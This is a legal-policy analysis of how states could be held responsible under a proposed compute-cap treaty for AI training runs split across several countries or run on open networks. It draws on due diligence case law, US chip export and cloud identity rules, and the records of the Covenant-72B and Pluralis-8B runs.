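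The ICJ's climate opinion dealt with damage that also results from many contributions, most of them too small to cause it alone, and the court did not excuse states on that ground. As Slaughter and May explain, concurrent causes do not exempt a state, and proof that a breach caused damage is needed only if somebody seeks reparation. Compensation requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage, according to HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world*. So C could be responsible for failing to act even if it owed no compensation.

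However, the opinion concerns states that have failed in their own duties. Foster (2025), a law professor at the University of Auckland, describes those duties as acting with due diligence and doing their utmost to limit climate change. A state that had met them would not become responsible just because global emissions were still too high. Under the opinion, then, a state cannot excuse a breach by saying its contribution was small, but only the treaty can make hosting a small part of a run a breach.

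A has the weakest case for denying responsibility. Its company designed and directed the entire run, and the draft's phrase "any entity within its jurisdiction" most naturally includes a company incorporated and managed in A. If A knew about the run and let it continue, it has probably breached Article IV. Whether B and C are responsible is much less certain, because a court might find that a host merely rents out equipment. The difference between 25% and 35% of the computation has no legal significance, so C would have a better defence than B only if it knew less about the run.

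Clearer wording would remove most of the doubt. The table shows how four versions of the duty would apply, assuming that A's government knew what its company was doing and none of the three intervened.

| The state must not permit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above the cap on its territory | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Its companies to direct a run whose total exceeds the cap | Breach | No breach | No breach |
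| Anyone to direct or host any part of a run whose total exceeds the cap | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Anyone to direct such a run, or to host part of it if the state knew or should have known the total | Breach | Depends on B's knowledge | Depends on C's knowledge |

The version that depends on the host's knowledge seems best. A clause could read: "Each Party shall prevent any person within its jurisdiction, or using chips on its territory, from directing or contributing computation to a training run whose total computation across all sites exceeds the cap. A Party that only hosts computation breaches this duty if it knew or should have known that the total would exceed the cap and failed to act."

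This still requires the parties to prevent the whole run, but it spares C from responsibility for computing it could not have discovered. The words "should have known" are essential because, if only actual knowledge counted, a government that never asked its data centres about foreign customers would be safer from legal claims than one that did.

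## What a host state must do about training directed from abroad

Whether State B should have known about the rest of the run depends on what a careful government would ask when a foreign company rents 350 chips. International courts have answered much of this question in disputes over warships, mines and pulp mills. Governments now need to apply those rulings to AI, because developers already rent chips abroad in large numbers.

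### Developers that rent chips abroad

The best-documented customers are Chinese. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent time on them in other countries. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that several were trying to reserve capacity before Washington tightened its rules. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving chips overseas, and smaller AI laboratories were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia. An earlier report in the same newspaper described China's technology giants moving model training abroad for the same reason.

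Since at least the summer, US authorities had been studying how Chinese companies legally rent chips overseas. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, describes one agency's effort to map the practice after a Chinese model called Kimi K3 drew attention to this gap in the export controls. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap when it took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions.

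The customers reacted quickly. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. It describes renting overseas as a crucial workaround for Chinese developers and reports that most of the data centres are in Southeast Asia.

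Most of this reporting relies on unnamed sources, and it does not include the FLOP of any run or how a developer divided a run between countries. It is good evidence that running jobs directed from abroad is an ordinary business, but weak evidence of how often such a job is part of a larger run.

The US rule also has a different purpose from a compute limit. Whether it applies depends on where the customer's parent company is headquartered, while a compute limit would apply to any developer whose run was too large. But both require somebody in the host country to find out who is using the chips and what for.

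### From warships to the climate

The duty to find out has a long history. *Cyber Due Diligence* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) traces the modern idea of due diligence to a series of arbitrations in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The most famous concerned the Alabama, a ship that a yard near Liverpool built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain was neutral, and American diplomats had warned it what the ship was for. The Alabama left port unarmed in July 1862, before the British authorities acted on an order to detain it. Two other vessels from Britain brought its guns to the Azores, and the Alabama went on to capture dozens of American merchant ships.

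The two countries took the dispute to arbitration under an 1871 treaty. The treaty required a neutral state to use "due diligence" to stop anyone from fitting out a warship in its jurisdiction if it had reasonable ground to believe that the ship would attack a country it was at peace with. In 1872 the arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold. They held that a neutral state's care had to be proportionate to the risk that its failure would pose to the warring sides. They also rejected Britain's excuse that its own laws gave it too little power to act.

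The Alabama resembles a split training run because its hull and guns left Britain separately, and neither was a warship by itself. But both came from one country, so the British government could have put the evidence together, whereas State B's government can see only its own part of the run.

The Corfu Channel case dealt with how to prove what a government knew. In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. The ICJ said in 1949 that a state does not necessarily know about an unlawful act just because it happened on its territory. But the state's control over its territory makes it hard for the victim to get direct proof, so a court may rely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines, so the judges inferred that its government knew. They held that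 a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between the two countries. The ICJ held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them and monitor private operators. It found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties by authorising the mills without first giving a joint river commission the information that a 1975 treaty required, but it did not find that Uruguay had broken its duty to prevent pollution. This outcome is even more useful for a compute treaty, because it shows that a state can be at fault for skipping a required step even if nobody proves that damage followed.

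A year later the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, gave an opinion on companies that explore or mine the deep seabed, each of which needs a state to sponsor it. The judges said that the sponsor must do its utmost to secure the company's good behaviour but does not guarantee it. The sponsor needs laws and a way to enforce them, because a contract with the company is not enough. The judges also said that riskier activities require more care, and that measures adequate today may become inadequate as people learn more about the risks.

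The ICJ drew on both decisions in its climate opinion of July 2025. According to Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025), a legal analysis of the opinion, the court treated due diligence as an objective standard, so a state cannot decide for itself how much effort is enough. A state must have a national system of laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, monitor how that system works, and actively seek relevant scientific information.

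### Knowledge, capacity and risk

Under these cases, the standard depends mainly on what the state knew or could have found out, what it was able to do, and how serious the danger was.

The inference of knowledge in Corfu Channel would give little support to a complaint against B. Lookouts can see a ship laying mines, but B's operator sees a paying customer, 350 busy chips and some encrypted traffic, just as it would with an ordinary job. A court might infer that B's government knew about a large training job, but probably not that the government knew about the sites in A and C. A duty that also covers what B should have known is broader, because it includes what B would have learned by asking.

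The duty to look for scientific information matters here too. Before anyone had trained a sizeable model over ordinary internet links, a reasonable official could have assumed that 350 chips in B were doing a self-contained job. That assumption became unsafe in 2024, when INTELLECT-1 was trained over such links, and Google has since published better methods. B could not claim ignorance after a warning from another government, just as Britain could not after the American warnings in the Alabama case. The same would be true if the technical body told B that the same company was training the same model in C.

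B's government can order the operator to answer questions or switch off the chips, but it has no power over the sites in A and C. Due diligence requires B to use the powers it has and pass the laws it needs, but not to inspect another country's data centre. Under the climate opinion, a state with greater capabilities and resources must do more than one with fewer, but limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption".

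B could argue that the danger is not serious, because people can already download dozens of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and one more at twice the cap would hardly threaten anyone. The other parties could reply that they agreed on the cap because they consider the development of more powerful AI extremely dangerous, and that B accepted this judgement when it joined. The reply seems right among parties, since a cap would be useless if each host could decide which violations were harmless. A court judging a state outside the treaty would have to assess the danger for itself.

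### Whether general duties already cover training

Lawyers disagree about how much of this binds a host state that has not signed a specific treaty. The debate is most developed for cyber operations, where hackers in one country routinely attack computers in another. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that a patchwork of existing duties already requires states to take reasonable steps against online harm, so it is a mistake to ask whether states have accepted a rule called "cyber due diligence". These duties include the Corfu Channel principle, the duty to prevent significant harm across borders, and duties under human rights law and the laws of war.

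In *Handle with Care*, Coco and Dias (2024) extend their argument to AI. They say that the Corfu Channel principle covers acts that a state knows or should know are coming from its territory, including those of private groups, and that these need not be wrongful acts of another state.

In a 2019 article on the role of due diligence in international law, Neil McDonald took the narrower view that a state owes due diligence only where a specific rule requires it, so a lawyer has to identify the rule before asking how much care it demands. The climate opinion supports him, since the ICJ described due diligence as a standard for judging how a state carries out some other obligation, not as an obligation in itself. Coco and de Souza Dias also describe it as a standard of conduct, and differ from McDonald mainly over how far the general rules extend.

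Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a legal obligation in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, but called this a voluntary, non-binding norm. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, treats a similar rule as already binding. Coco and de Souza Dias count Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among the states sceptical of a binding rule. Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence as an obligation.

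Even if Coco and Dias are right about the law, the general duties they describe don't fit a training run well. The Corfu Channel principle applies to acts contrary to the rights of other states, and Coco and Dias's examples involve using AI, such as to spread disinformation about elections, rather than training it. Without a treaty, it is hard to say which state's rights a company violates by training a model.

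The duty to prevent harm across borders looks more promising because it covers lawful activities. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes that had damaged land in the United States. But fumes do damage by crossing the border, whereas a model does damage only if someone misuses it or it acts harmfully once running. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities are also limited to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". A state that wanted B to stop the run would need to persuade a court that training a model of this size creates a foreseeable risk of significant harm. It would probably fail, because so many comparable models are already in circulation.

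A treaty would make the complaint much easier. If the parties promised one another not to permit any run above the cap, a run of 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP would be contrary to the rights of every other party, and nobody would have to prove that the model was dangerous. The 1871 treaty did something similar in the Alabama dispute. Britain denied that the treaty's rules on neutrality had been law when the ship sailed, but it agreed that the arbitrators should apply them anyway, which removed that argument from the case.

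A duty "not to permit" the run would still leave B a defence. If its government asked no questions, and the customer would have lied in reply, B could argue that no reasonable inquiry would have uncovered the other sites. An express duty to ask would remove this defence, because B would be in breach for failing to ask, whatever the customer would have said. Uruguay lost on its procedural duties in the same way. A compute treaty should therefore list the questions a host has to ask.

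### The American proposal on foreign customers

The United States has already drafted such questions. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The proposal was based on a January 2021 executive order that called for checks on the identity of foreign customers, mainly to catch hackers, and an October 2023 order that added reports on AI training.

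Under the proposal, a cloud company would have to verify the identity of each foreign customer. It would also have to tell the government when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The company would have to report the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. American cloud companies would have to impose similar checks on foreign resellers, which buy their computing power and sell it on, and cut off resellers that did not report. The government could also restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for foreign persons in countries with a record of abuse.

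The proposal would put the United States in roughly B's position, with local companies supplying chips to a developer abroad. Like the proposal, a treaty should deal with resellers and cover a training run as well as the customer's name. The proposal's main weakness for this purpose is that each cloud company would report its own transaction, and the underlying law does not require the company to ask about other sites. The proposal also requires a report only when a company actually knows, so a treaty should hold cloud companies to the "should have known" standard instead.

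The proposal does not seem to have become law. AGORA's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training and the duties on resellers. The revocation left the 2021 order on identity checks in place.

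The November 2026 rule brings back part of the idea through export controls. Data centres, chip manufacturers and exporters must investigate their customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions and new licensing requirements. Host governments therefore have a reason to supervise their data centres even without a compute treaty, though the United States alone set the standard.

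### What State B should ask

A host's checklist under a compute treaty could look like this:

| What B needs | Who supplies it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's identity and ultimate owner | The operator, and any reseller between it and the customer | Before the customer gets access |
| The run's identifying number and estimated total FLOP | The customer, with confirmation from the technical body | Before training starts |
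| A list of all other sites training the same model | The customer, with confirmation from the technical body | Before training starts, and whenever a site joins |
| The chip-hours used and any change in the type of work | The operator | Every week during the job |
| The power to halt the job | B's law and the operator's contract | Before B accepts any large foreign job |

Identity comes first because the other answers are of little use if B does not know who gave them. A data centre's operator may have only a reseller's name. The i2Coalition (2024), an industry group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the American proposal ignored some providers' limited access to customer information. The complaint is fair, but it is a reason to put the same duty on each company in the chain. If a reseller refuses to identify its customer, B can require the operator to refuse the job.

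The host state has to ask about the run before it starts. At the speeds assumed in the example, B's 350 chips would pass the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about eight hours. An official who waited until the end of the month to read the operator's report would learn about the run after the model was finished.

Under the combined counting rule, the run would already have an identifying number. B would ask the customer for it and check it with the technical body. This is better than relying on the customer's word alone, because to deceive B, the developer would have to give the same false figure to A's government and the technical body too.

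The question about other sites matters most for a split run. The new US rule is a good model for how to ask it, but sets the threshold wrongly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the licence requirement applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is each chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, and added up over all the chips. The rule counts together "linked data centers" that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

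At its rated 16-bit speed, an H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold of 12 million units is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. B's 350 chips come to 5.5 million units and C's 250 to 4.0 million. Even if the rule combined them, the total of 9.5 million would be below the threshold. It would pass only if A's 400 chips were added. Yet the 600 chips in B and C could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days. A compute treaty could borrow the idea of linked data centres, but it should add up the FLOP of the whole run, because a threshold based on chip capacity doesn't account for how long the chips operate. The treaty would also need to specify whether unrelated operators count as linked if their machines exchange updates only every half hour or so.

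B should repeat its checks during the job, because a company could rent 350 chips to run a chatbot and switch them to training a week later. The US rule also applies to changes after the original export. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers a data centre that later starts giving companies based in China or the other listed countries access above the threshold. That rule concerns changes in who is served and how much computing power they get, whereas a compute treaty would have to cover changes in the type of work. B's chips perform about 0.2×10²⁴ FLOP a week, and B could also use weekly records to check whether the job was staying within its declared share.

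Finally, B needs to be able to stop the job quickly. The whole run passes the cap on about day 12. If B learned the truth on day 10 but needed a week to get a court order, the run would pass the cap before B could stop the job. The Alabama award suggests that weak domestic law would not excuse the delay. B should therefore pass a law that allows officials to suspend a job at once, with a court hearing afterwards. It should also require operators to put a matching clause in their contracts.

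Operators can cut off customers when they have a strong enough reason. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne Data Centers dropped Speedmatrix after the United States put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist. An American decision prompted the cutoff, so the case does not show that Malaysia's government could have ordered it.

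In the example, an honest customer would declare a total of 2.0×10²⁴ FLOP, and the checklist would require B to refuse the job. If the customer had no number, B would have to keep the chips from starting until the technical body confirmed the run.

A customer who lied more carefully could register three separate runs, one for each site, and tell B that its 0.7×10²⁴ FLOP made up one entire run. If B had asked every question, confirmed the number and seen nothing suspicious in the operator's records, it would have met its duty even though it had hosted 35% of an illegal run. It would not have met its duty if it had ignored a warning or an obvious sign, such as the operator reporting regular exchanges of data with a data centre the customer had not declared.

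### Cost, confidentiality and small hosts

Cloud companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that identity checks would be expensive, and the bureau accepted that at least some of them would face extra costs. The burden is proportionally larger for small jobs. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost a million dollars, so B's part would cost the customer roughly $700,000, and a few hours of paperwork would add little to that. But a job at the reporting threshold would cost only about $10,000, and a full investigation of the customer could cost the operator its whole profit.

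A treaty could require a short form for jobs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP and a full check above that. The short form would still have to include the run's number and its other sites. Otherwise a developer could divide the example run into a little over twenty pieces, each just small enough to avoid the full check.

The i2Coalition also complained that the American proposal did not coherently define the services it covered and set too few standards for a compliant identity check. A compute treaty could avoid most of the first problem by defining its scope by covered chips and FLOP instead of classifying cloud products. The second is a drafting problem, and a standard form used by every party would help.

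Some commenters warned that foreign customers would move to companies in other countries, and others thought that skilled criminals would get around the checks. The first risk is much smaller under a treaty than under one country's law, because every party would ask the same questions, though a developer could still go to a state outside the treaty. Evasion is also harder for AI training than for hacking, because this developer needs to pay for hundreds of scarce chips for three weeks, while a hacker may need only one cheap server for an afternoon. False documents might still fool one operator, so B should also check with A and the technical body.

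Confidentiality is a more serious concern. Developers do not want a foreign government, or a cloud company that may also be a competitor, to learn what they are training and where. Privacy law can also restrict sharing customers' details, and several commenters on the American rules raised the European Union's data protection law. But B does not need the developer's code or training data for its checks. The customer could give its list of sites directly to the technical body. That body would tell B only whether the number was valid, how many FLOP B's share should be, and whether the whole run was within the cap, and the operator would learn even less.

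This arrangement makes the technical body a valuable target for spies. It also makes B dependent on a body in which the United States and China would have the most power, at least under the MIRI draft. A government that distrusted the body could itself ask for the list of sites, but it would have to persuade developers that it could keep the list secret.

Small states might object that they have no officials who understand AI training. The climate opinion partly supports this objection, because it makes the required effort depend on a state's capabilities. The Seabed Disputes Chamber was stricter, saying that a sponsoring state's main duties are the same for developed and developing countries, because companies might otherwise register in "sponsoring States of convenience". Similarly, if hosts with weak regulators had lighter duties, developers that wanted to break the cap would rent chips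 there.

The two approaches are compatible if the treaty separates routine questions from technical investigation. Any state that hosts hundreds of advanced chips can require a form, check a number and give an official the power to stop a job. Examining a customer's software or interpreting network traffic takes specialists, and a small host could ask the technical body to send some. A host that had too few experts and refused this help would struggle to argue that it had done its utmost.

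## Open networks in which anyone can contribute computing power

State B's checklist starts with a customer that has a name, an owner and a contract. A permissionless network has no such customer. Anyone with suitable hardware can join, so a single run may use chips belonging to dozens or hundreds of strangers in unknown countries. Two such networks produced sizeable models in the first half of 2026, and their records are the best evidence of whether a state could be held responsible for such a run under a treaty.

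### How strangers train a model together

The larger of the two models is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe. A company called Covenant AI organised the run on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public record of transactions that many computers keep jointly) that pays people in its own cryptocurrency for AI work. A participant, or "peer", went through these stages:

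1. **Joining.** The peer registered an ID on the blockchain. It needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips but nobody's permission.
2. **Receiving work.** The peer got a share of the training data, trained its copy of the model for 20 minutes, and uploaded a compressed update to online storage that the others could read.
3. **Scoring.** A program called the validator tested whether the update improved the model. It chose up to 20 updates per round, and every peer downloaded and applied them.
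4. **Payment.** The peer earned cryptocurrency according to its scores.
5. **Leaving.** The peer stopped submitting updates, and another took its place.

The scoring has to catch peers that copy someone else's update to collect the money. The validator therefore tests each update on both the data it assigned to that peer and other data. An honest peer's update should improve the model more on the assigned data, so a peer whose update does better on the other data gets a negative score. The peers also scale down unusually large updates so that none can dominate the result. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial of this system, called Gauntlet, on a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

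The system behind Pluralis-8B instead splits the model itself into seven consecutive stages, as described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the AGORA archive of AI laws. Each machine holds one stage, and coordinating programs pass every batch of data through one machine per stage and back again. No outside contributor ever has the whole model.

A new machine applies to a service called the Authorizer, which checks its hardware, its connection and whether its owner has altered the software. The Authorizer then assigns it a stage and issues a credential that expires unless renewed. The machine usually spends about seven hours catching up before its work counts. A machine that leaves drops out of the network's directory.

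| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | about 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Total FLOP | about 4.8×10²³ | 2.6×10²² by the usual rule, 3.1×10²² measured |
| Contributors | at least 70 peers | 330 machines with 176 operators |
| Active at one time | 16.9 peers on average | about 60 outside machines |
| Minimum hardware | eight B200 chips | one chip with 24 GB of memory |

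The two totals for Pluralis-8B differ partly because its machines repeat some calculations to save memory, and the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token does not include these repeats.

### Where these runs fall under the draft

Both runs fall between the MIRI draft's reporting threshold and its cap, so they would have been legal with advance notice and approval. But inspectors must approve each run on site, and they could hardly visit 330 machines, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. Read literally, Article IV would ban Pluralis-8B even though the run used about 3% of the permitted computation.

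Training Covenant-72B used almost half the computation the cap allows. If the peers had instead spent that computation on improving a model older than the treaty, they would have used nearly five times the separate limit on post-training.

The resulting model scored 67.1% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text in its own data centres. Clark (2026, *ImportAI 449*) thinks people would have been pleased with the new model in 2023 or 2024 but that it now looks a bit old-fashioned.

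Larger projects have followed, but they are not yet good examples of open participation. Macrocosmos trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 48 A100 chips, all in five American data centres, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes permissionless participation as a later step. The 48 chips have a slightly lower combined rated speed than 16 H100s, so they would not have counted as a covered chip cluster under the MIRI draft.

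BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan for the part of Bittensor that produced Covenant-72B to train a larger model, with a trillion parameters. If every parameter were active for every token, such a model would pass the cap after only about 170 billion tokens.

### The organising company

The state responsible for Pluralis-8B is easy to identify because the training run depended on one company, Pluralis. Avraham and colleagues, who work there, concede that "this run was not decentralized" and needed particular machines belonging to the company, although they introduce Agora, the training system, as one that no single entity orchestrates. Pluralis trained the model alone for the first 5,000 of about 60,000 steps. After that, it ran every machine in the model's first and last stages, and its machines did all the averaging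 that kept the copies of each stage consistent.

Those two stages contained 12 of the model's 32 layers, so Pluralis did more than a third of the arithmetic itself. It also had machines in the other five stages and saved copies of the model during training, so it had the complete model, which no contributor could assemble. If its home state had ordered it to switch off the 24 machines in the first and last stages, the run would have stopped everywhere, because every batch had to pass through both stages.

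The evidence about Covenant AI is almost as strong. Its team chose the model's design and data. The team lengthened the training schedule when fewer peers took part than expected, and reduced the size of each combined update when progress stalled near the end. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a progress report from the organisers, adds that they revised the reward mechanism during the run to keep peers synchronised. The final fine-tuning, on about 14.8 billion tokens, took place outside the network.

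Covenant AI directed the run, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-1, even if others owned most of the chips. The run was "permissionless" only in the sense that anyone could contribute computing power. Because Covenant AI was in charge, its home state could have required it to declare the total computing power used and could have stopped it from continuing.

The organiser can leave while the network remains, which makes attribution difficult. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI quit Bittensor in April. Its founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, kept effective control of the three-person group that approves changes to the network, and that he had punished Covenant AI by suspending its payments.

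The next day, Steeves denied that he could suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said that he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's projects, and that this changed their payments as any investor's sale would. He did not respond to the accusation about the three-person group. After the split, he predicted that parts of Bittensor would soon run "headless".

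Dare and Steeves both had money at stake, so neither is a neutral witness. But both had worked with the network and still disagreed publicly about who controlled it, so an outside treaty inspector would find control even harder to determine.

### Other people who might answer for the run

If no organising company remains, holding the software's authors responsible would include people who had no part in the run. Pluralis has published Agora's code, so a stranger could later use it without telling the company. The team behind Gauntlet includes a researcher at Concordia University in Montreal, and it would be odd for Canada to answer for Covenant-72B because of that. Authors who also operate the run are responsible as its organisers, so a separate rule for authors is unnecessary.

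Whoever runs the validator is a better candidate, since the validator decides which updates enter the model. Templar's report describes how a validator that ran out of memory could put peers out of sync. But the validator, like the syncer in a Decoupled DiLoCo run, does little of the computation and can move to another country. The run should therefore not count toward the compute limit of the state hosting the validator, but that state should have to preserve the validator's records and be able to shut it down.

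The people who issue the cryptocurrency are further from the training. They can make a run profitable or unprofitable, but they need not know what model it is producing. Large holders also have influence. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a critical study of the network, models a reform that would tie pay more closely to performance, and finds that the reform would almost eliminate the link between rewards and the amount of cryptocurrency a participant has locked up in the network. The current link is evidence that investors can buy considerable influence over who gets paid, but it is weak evidence that any of them directed a particular run.

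Large contributors, by contrast, supply computing power but have little say in the design. Covenant-72B's rules, by design, kept any one of them from dominating the updates. Their home states should treat them like companies that rent out chips.

A government could also use a network as cover. Suppose A's government bought a large holding of the network's currency and paid for fifty machines. Under the effective-control test, another state would have to prove that A's officials controlled this particular run, for instance by choosing the model or deciding which updates to accept. Providing money and equipment would probably not be enough, just as it was not enough in the case of the contras. If A's state laboratory joined openly as a peer, its contribution would be A's act, but that would not make the rest of the run A's act.

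### Hosts with a sliver of the run

That leaves the states where the contributors' machines are. The live dashboard for Pluralis-8B shows where its machines are, but Avraham and colleagues do not break down contributions by country. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues count participants by blockchain ID. So for either run, nobody can fill in a table of FLOP by state like the one for the example run in states A, B and C.

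If 70 peers had split the training of Covenant-72B equally, each would have done about 6.8×10²¹ FLOP, which is below the draft's reporting threshold of 10²². But peers joined and left during the run, and one that took part in every round would have done about 2.8×10²² FLOP, above the threshold.

For Pluralis-8B, the outside machines did at most about 1.9×10²² FLOP in total, and the average operator did less than 2% of that. Two countries could each have hosted half of these machines without either reaching the threshold.

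In the example run, State B knows roughly how much work its 350 chips did but has to ask about the total. In an open network, the total is easy to find, because the organisers have to advertise the run to attract contributors. Pluralis, for example, posted its progress on a public website during training. A host government has more difficulty working out its own share, since it may not know which of its residents have joined.

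A host therefore could not easily claim that it had no way of knowing an open run was on course to exceed the cap. Its duty of due diligence would begin with reading what the organisers had published. A host with only a tiny share of the run would still have to act, but the size of its share should affect what counts as a reasonable effort. Nobody would expect the police to search houses for gaming computers, but a government could tell residents that joining the run was illegal and require data centres to refuse it.

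Data centres may be an important source of computing power for these networks. Half of the machines that outsiders contributed to Pluralis-8B had more than about 500 gigabytes of working memory, far more than an ordinary home computer. The L40S, which is designed for data centres, became the most common chip in the run. Many contributors were probably renting machines or using an employer's, and B's checks on cloud customers could cover them.

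Each peer in the Covenant-72B run used eight B200 chips, which together have a rated speed of about 18 H100s. Each peer's equipment would therefore count by itself as a covered chip cluster, which the MIRI draft would already have required to be in a declared facility. Open networks avoid this requirement only if they use small machines like those that trained Pluralis-8B.

One host acting alone would achieve little, though. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates to Covenant-72B in each round and the validator accepted 16.9, so replacements were usually available. When many contributors left Pluralis-8B at once around step 40,000, training recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. The parties would need to act at the same time, or act against the organiser.

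### What the public ledger can prove

Blockchain networks keep public records that are hard to alter. An inspector could use Bittensor's ledger to establish that a particular ID registered and took part, which is more than outsiders normally know about a private company's training run.

But an ID does not establish who a peer is or where it is located. Lidin and colleagues say "at least" 70 peers took part because IDs can change owners. One owner could also hold several IDs. The network can pay a peer without recording where its chips are, so the ledger can contain everything the network needs and still be useless for deciding which state hosted the work.

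Payments are a poor measure of FLOP too, because the validator rewards improvement in the model, so two peers could do the same arithmetic and earn different amounts. If every peer whose update the validator rejected had done a full round's work, the network performed about 44% more computation than went into the model, or 6.9×10²³ FLOP instead of 4.8×10²³. The European Commission's rule on artificial training data, which counts discarded samples, suggests counting this work as well. A treaty should say explicitly that it counts, since including it could determine whether a run nearer the cap is legal.

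The organiser's private records are likely to be better evidence. Pluralis kept a database of accounts and machines that recorded when each was active. It also logged attempts to join from 612 internet addresses, 208 of which it admitted. An address usually indicates a contributor's country, but contributors can disguise theirs by routing traffic through another country.

Connection times provide a rough check on a machine's location. Pluralis refused machines with a round-trip delay of more than 80 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an admitted machine could have been at most 8,000 kilometres from the server that measured the delay. A circle of that radius around New York includes most of Europe, so this test can rule out some false locations but seldom identifies a state.

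The peers that trained Covenant-72B exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company, which would presumably have had account details and traffic records. The United States could have asked for those records, or ordered Cloudflare to close the accounts, without locating any of the chips. An organiser that expected this could use another storage company.

### The case for allowing them

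A treaty could avoid these problems by banning permissionless training outright, but that would mean losing the benefits of open networks. Kryś and colleagues argue that such networks could give more people access to AI and offset the dominance of the largest companies. Covenant AI, for example, released its model under a licence that lets anyone use it. Kryś and colleagues also see a possible advantage in private data, such as conversations or car records, because owners could let a model learn from the data without handing it over.

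The worry about concentrated power might become more serious under a compute limit. A cap restrains the largest companies, but chip registration and approvals also give governments and approved data centres a say in who may train at all. For a university or volunteer group without a large cluster, an open network may be the only practical way to train a model in the permitted range.

Kryś and colleagues also warn that a fully decentralised network might have no off-switch and nobody obviously accountable for it. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if such networks stay well behind the leading companies and defences against misuse improve. That test is sensible for domestic regulation but works less well for the MIRI cap, which is meant to stop anyone from training above a fixed amount of compute, including people far behind the frontier.

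Volunteers could in principle reach the cap. Kryś and colleagues cite Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to medical research. At its peak it had 280,000 graphics chips and passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a speed at which a run would reach the cap in about 12 days. Training needs much more communication between machines than Folding@home did, so that speed is an upper bound. Pluralis, which used more than 1,700 consumer chips in an earlier open run, has stayed far below it.

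### Finding a state to answer

The most useful remedy is a duty on the organiser's home state, provided the treaty defines an organiser by what it does. The definition could cover anyone who chooses the model a network trains, controls who may join, or decides whose updates enter the model. Pluralis and Covenant AI would both qualify. Their home states would declare the run's total compute, obtain an identifying number for it, and ensure the organiser could stop it. Pluralis could stop a run by refusing to renew credentials. Covenant AI could do so by shutting down the validator, if nobody else was ready to run one.

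Approval would also need to work without a visit to every machine. This should be easier for open runs than for most others, because contributors need the software and data anyway. Both models were trained mainly on published collections of web text, which inspectors could examine from their own offices, along with the code.

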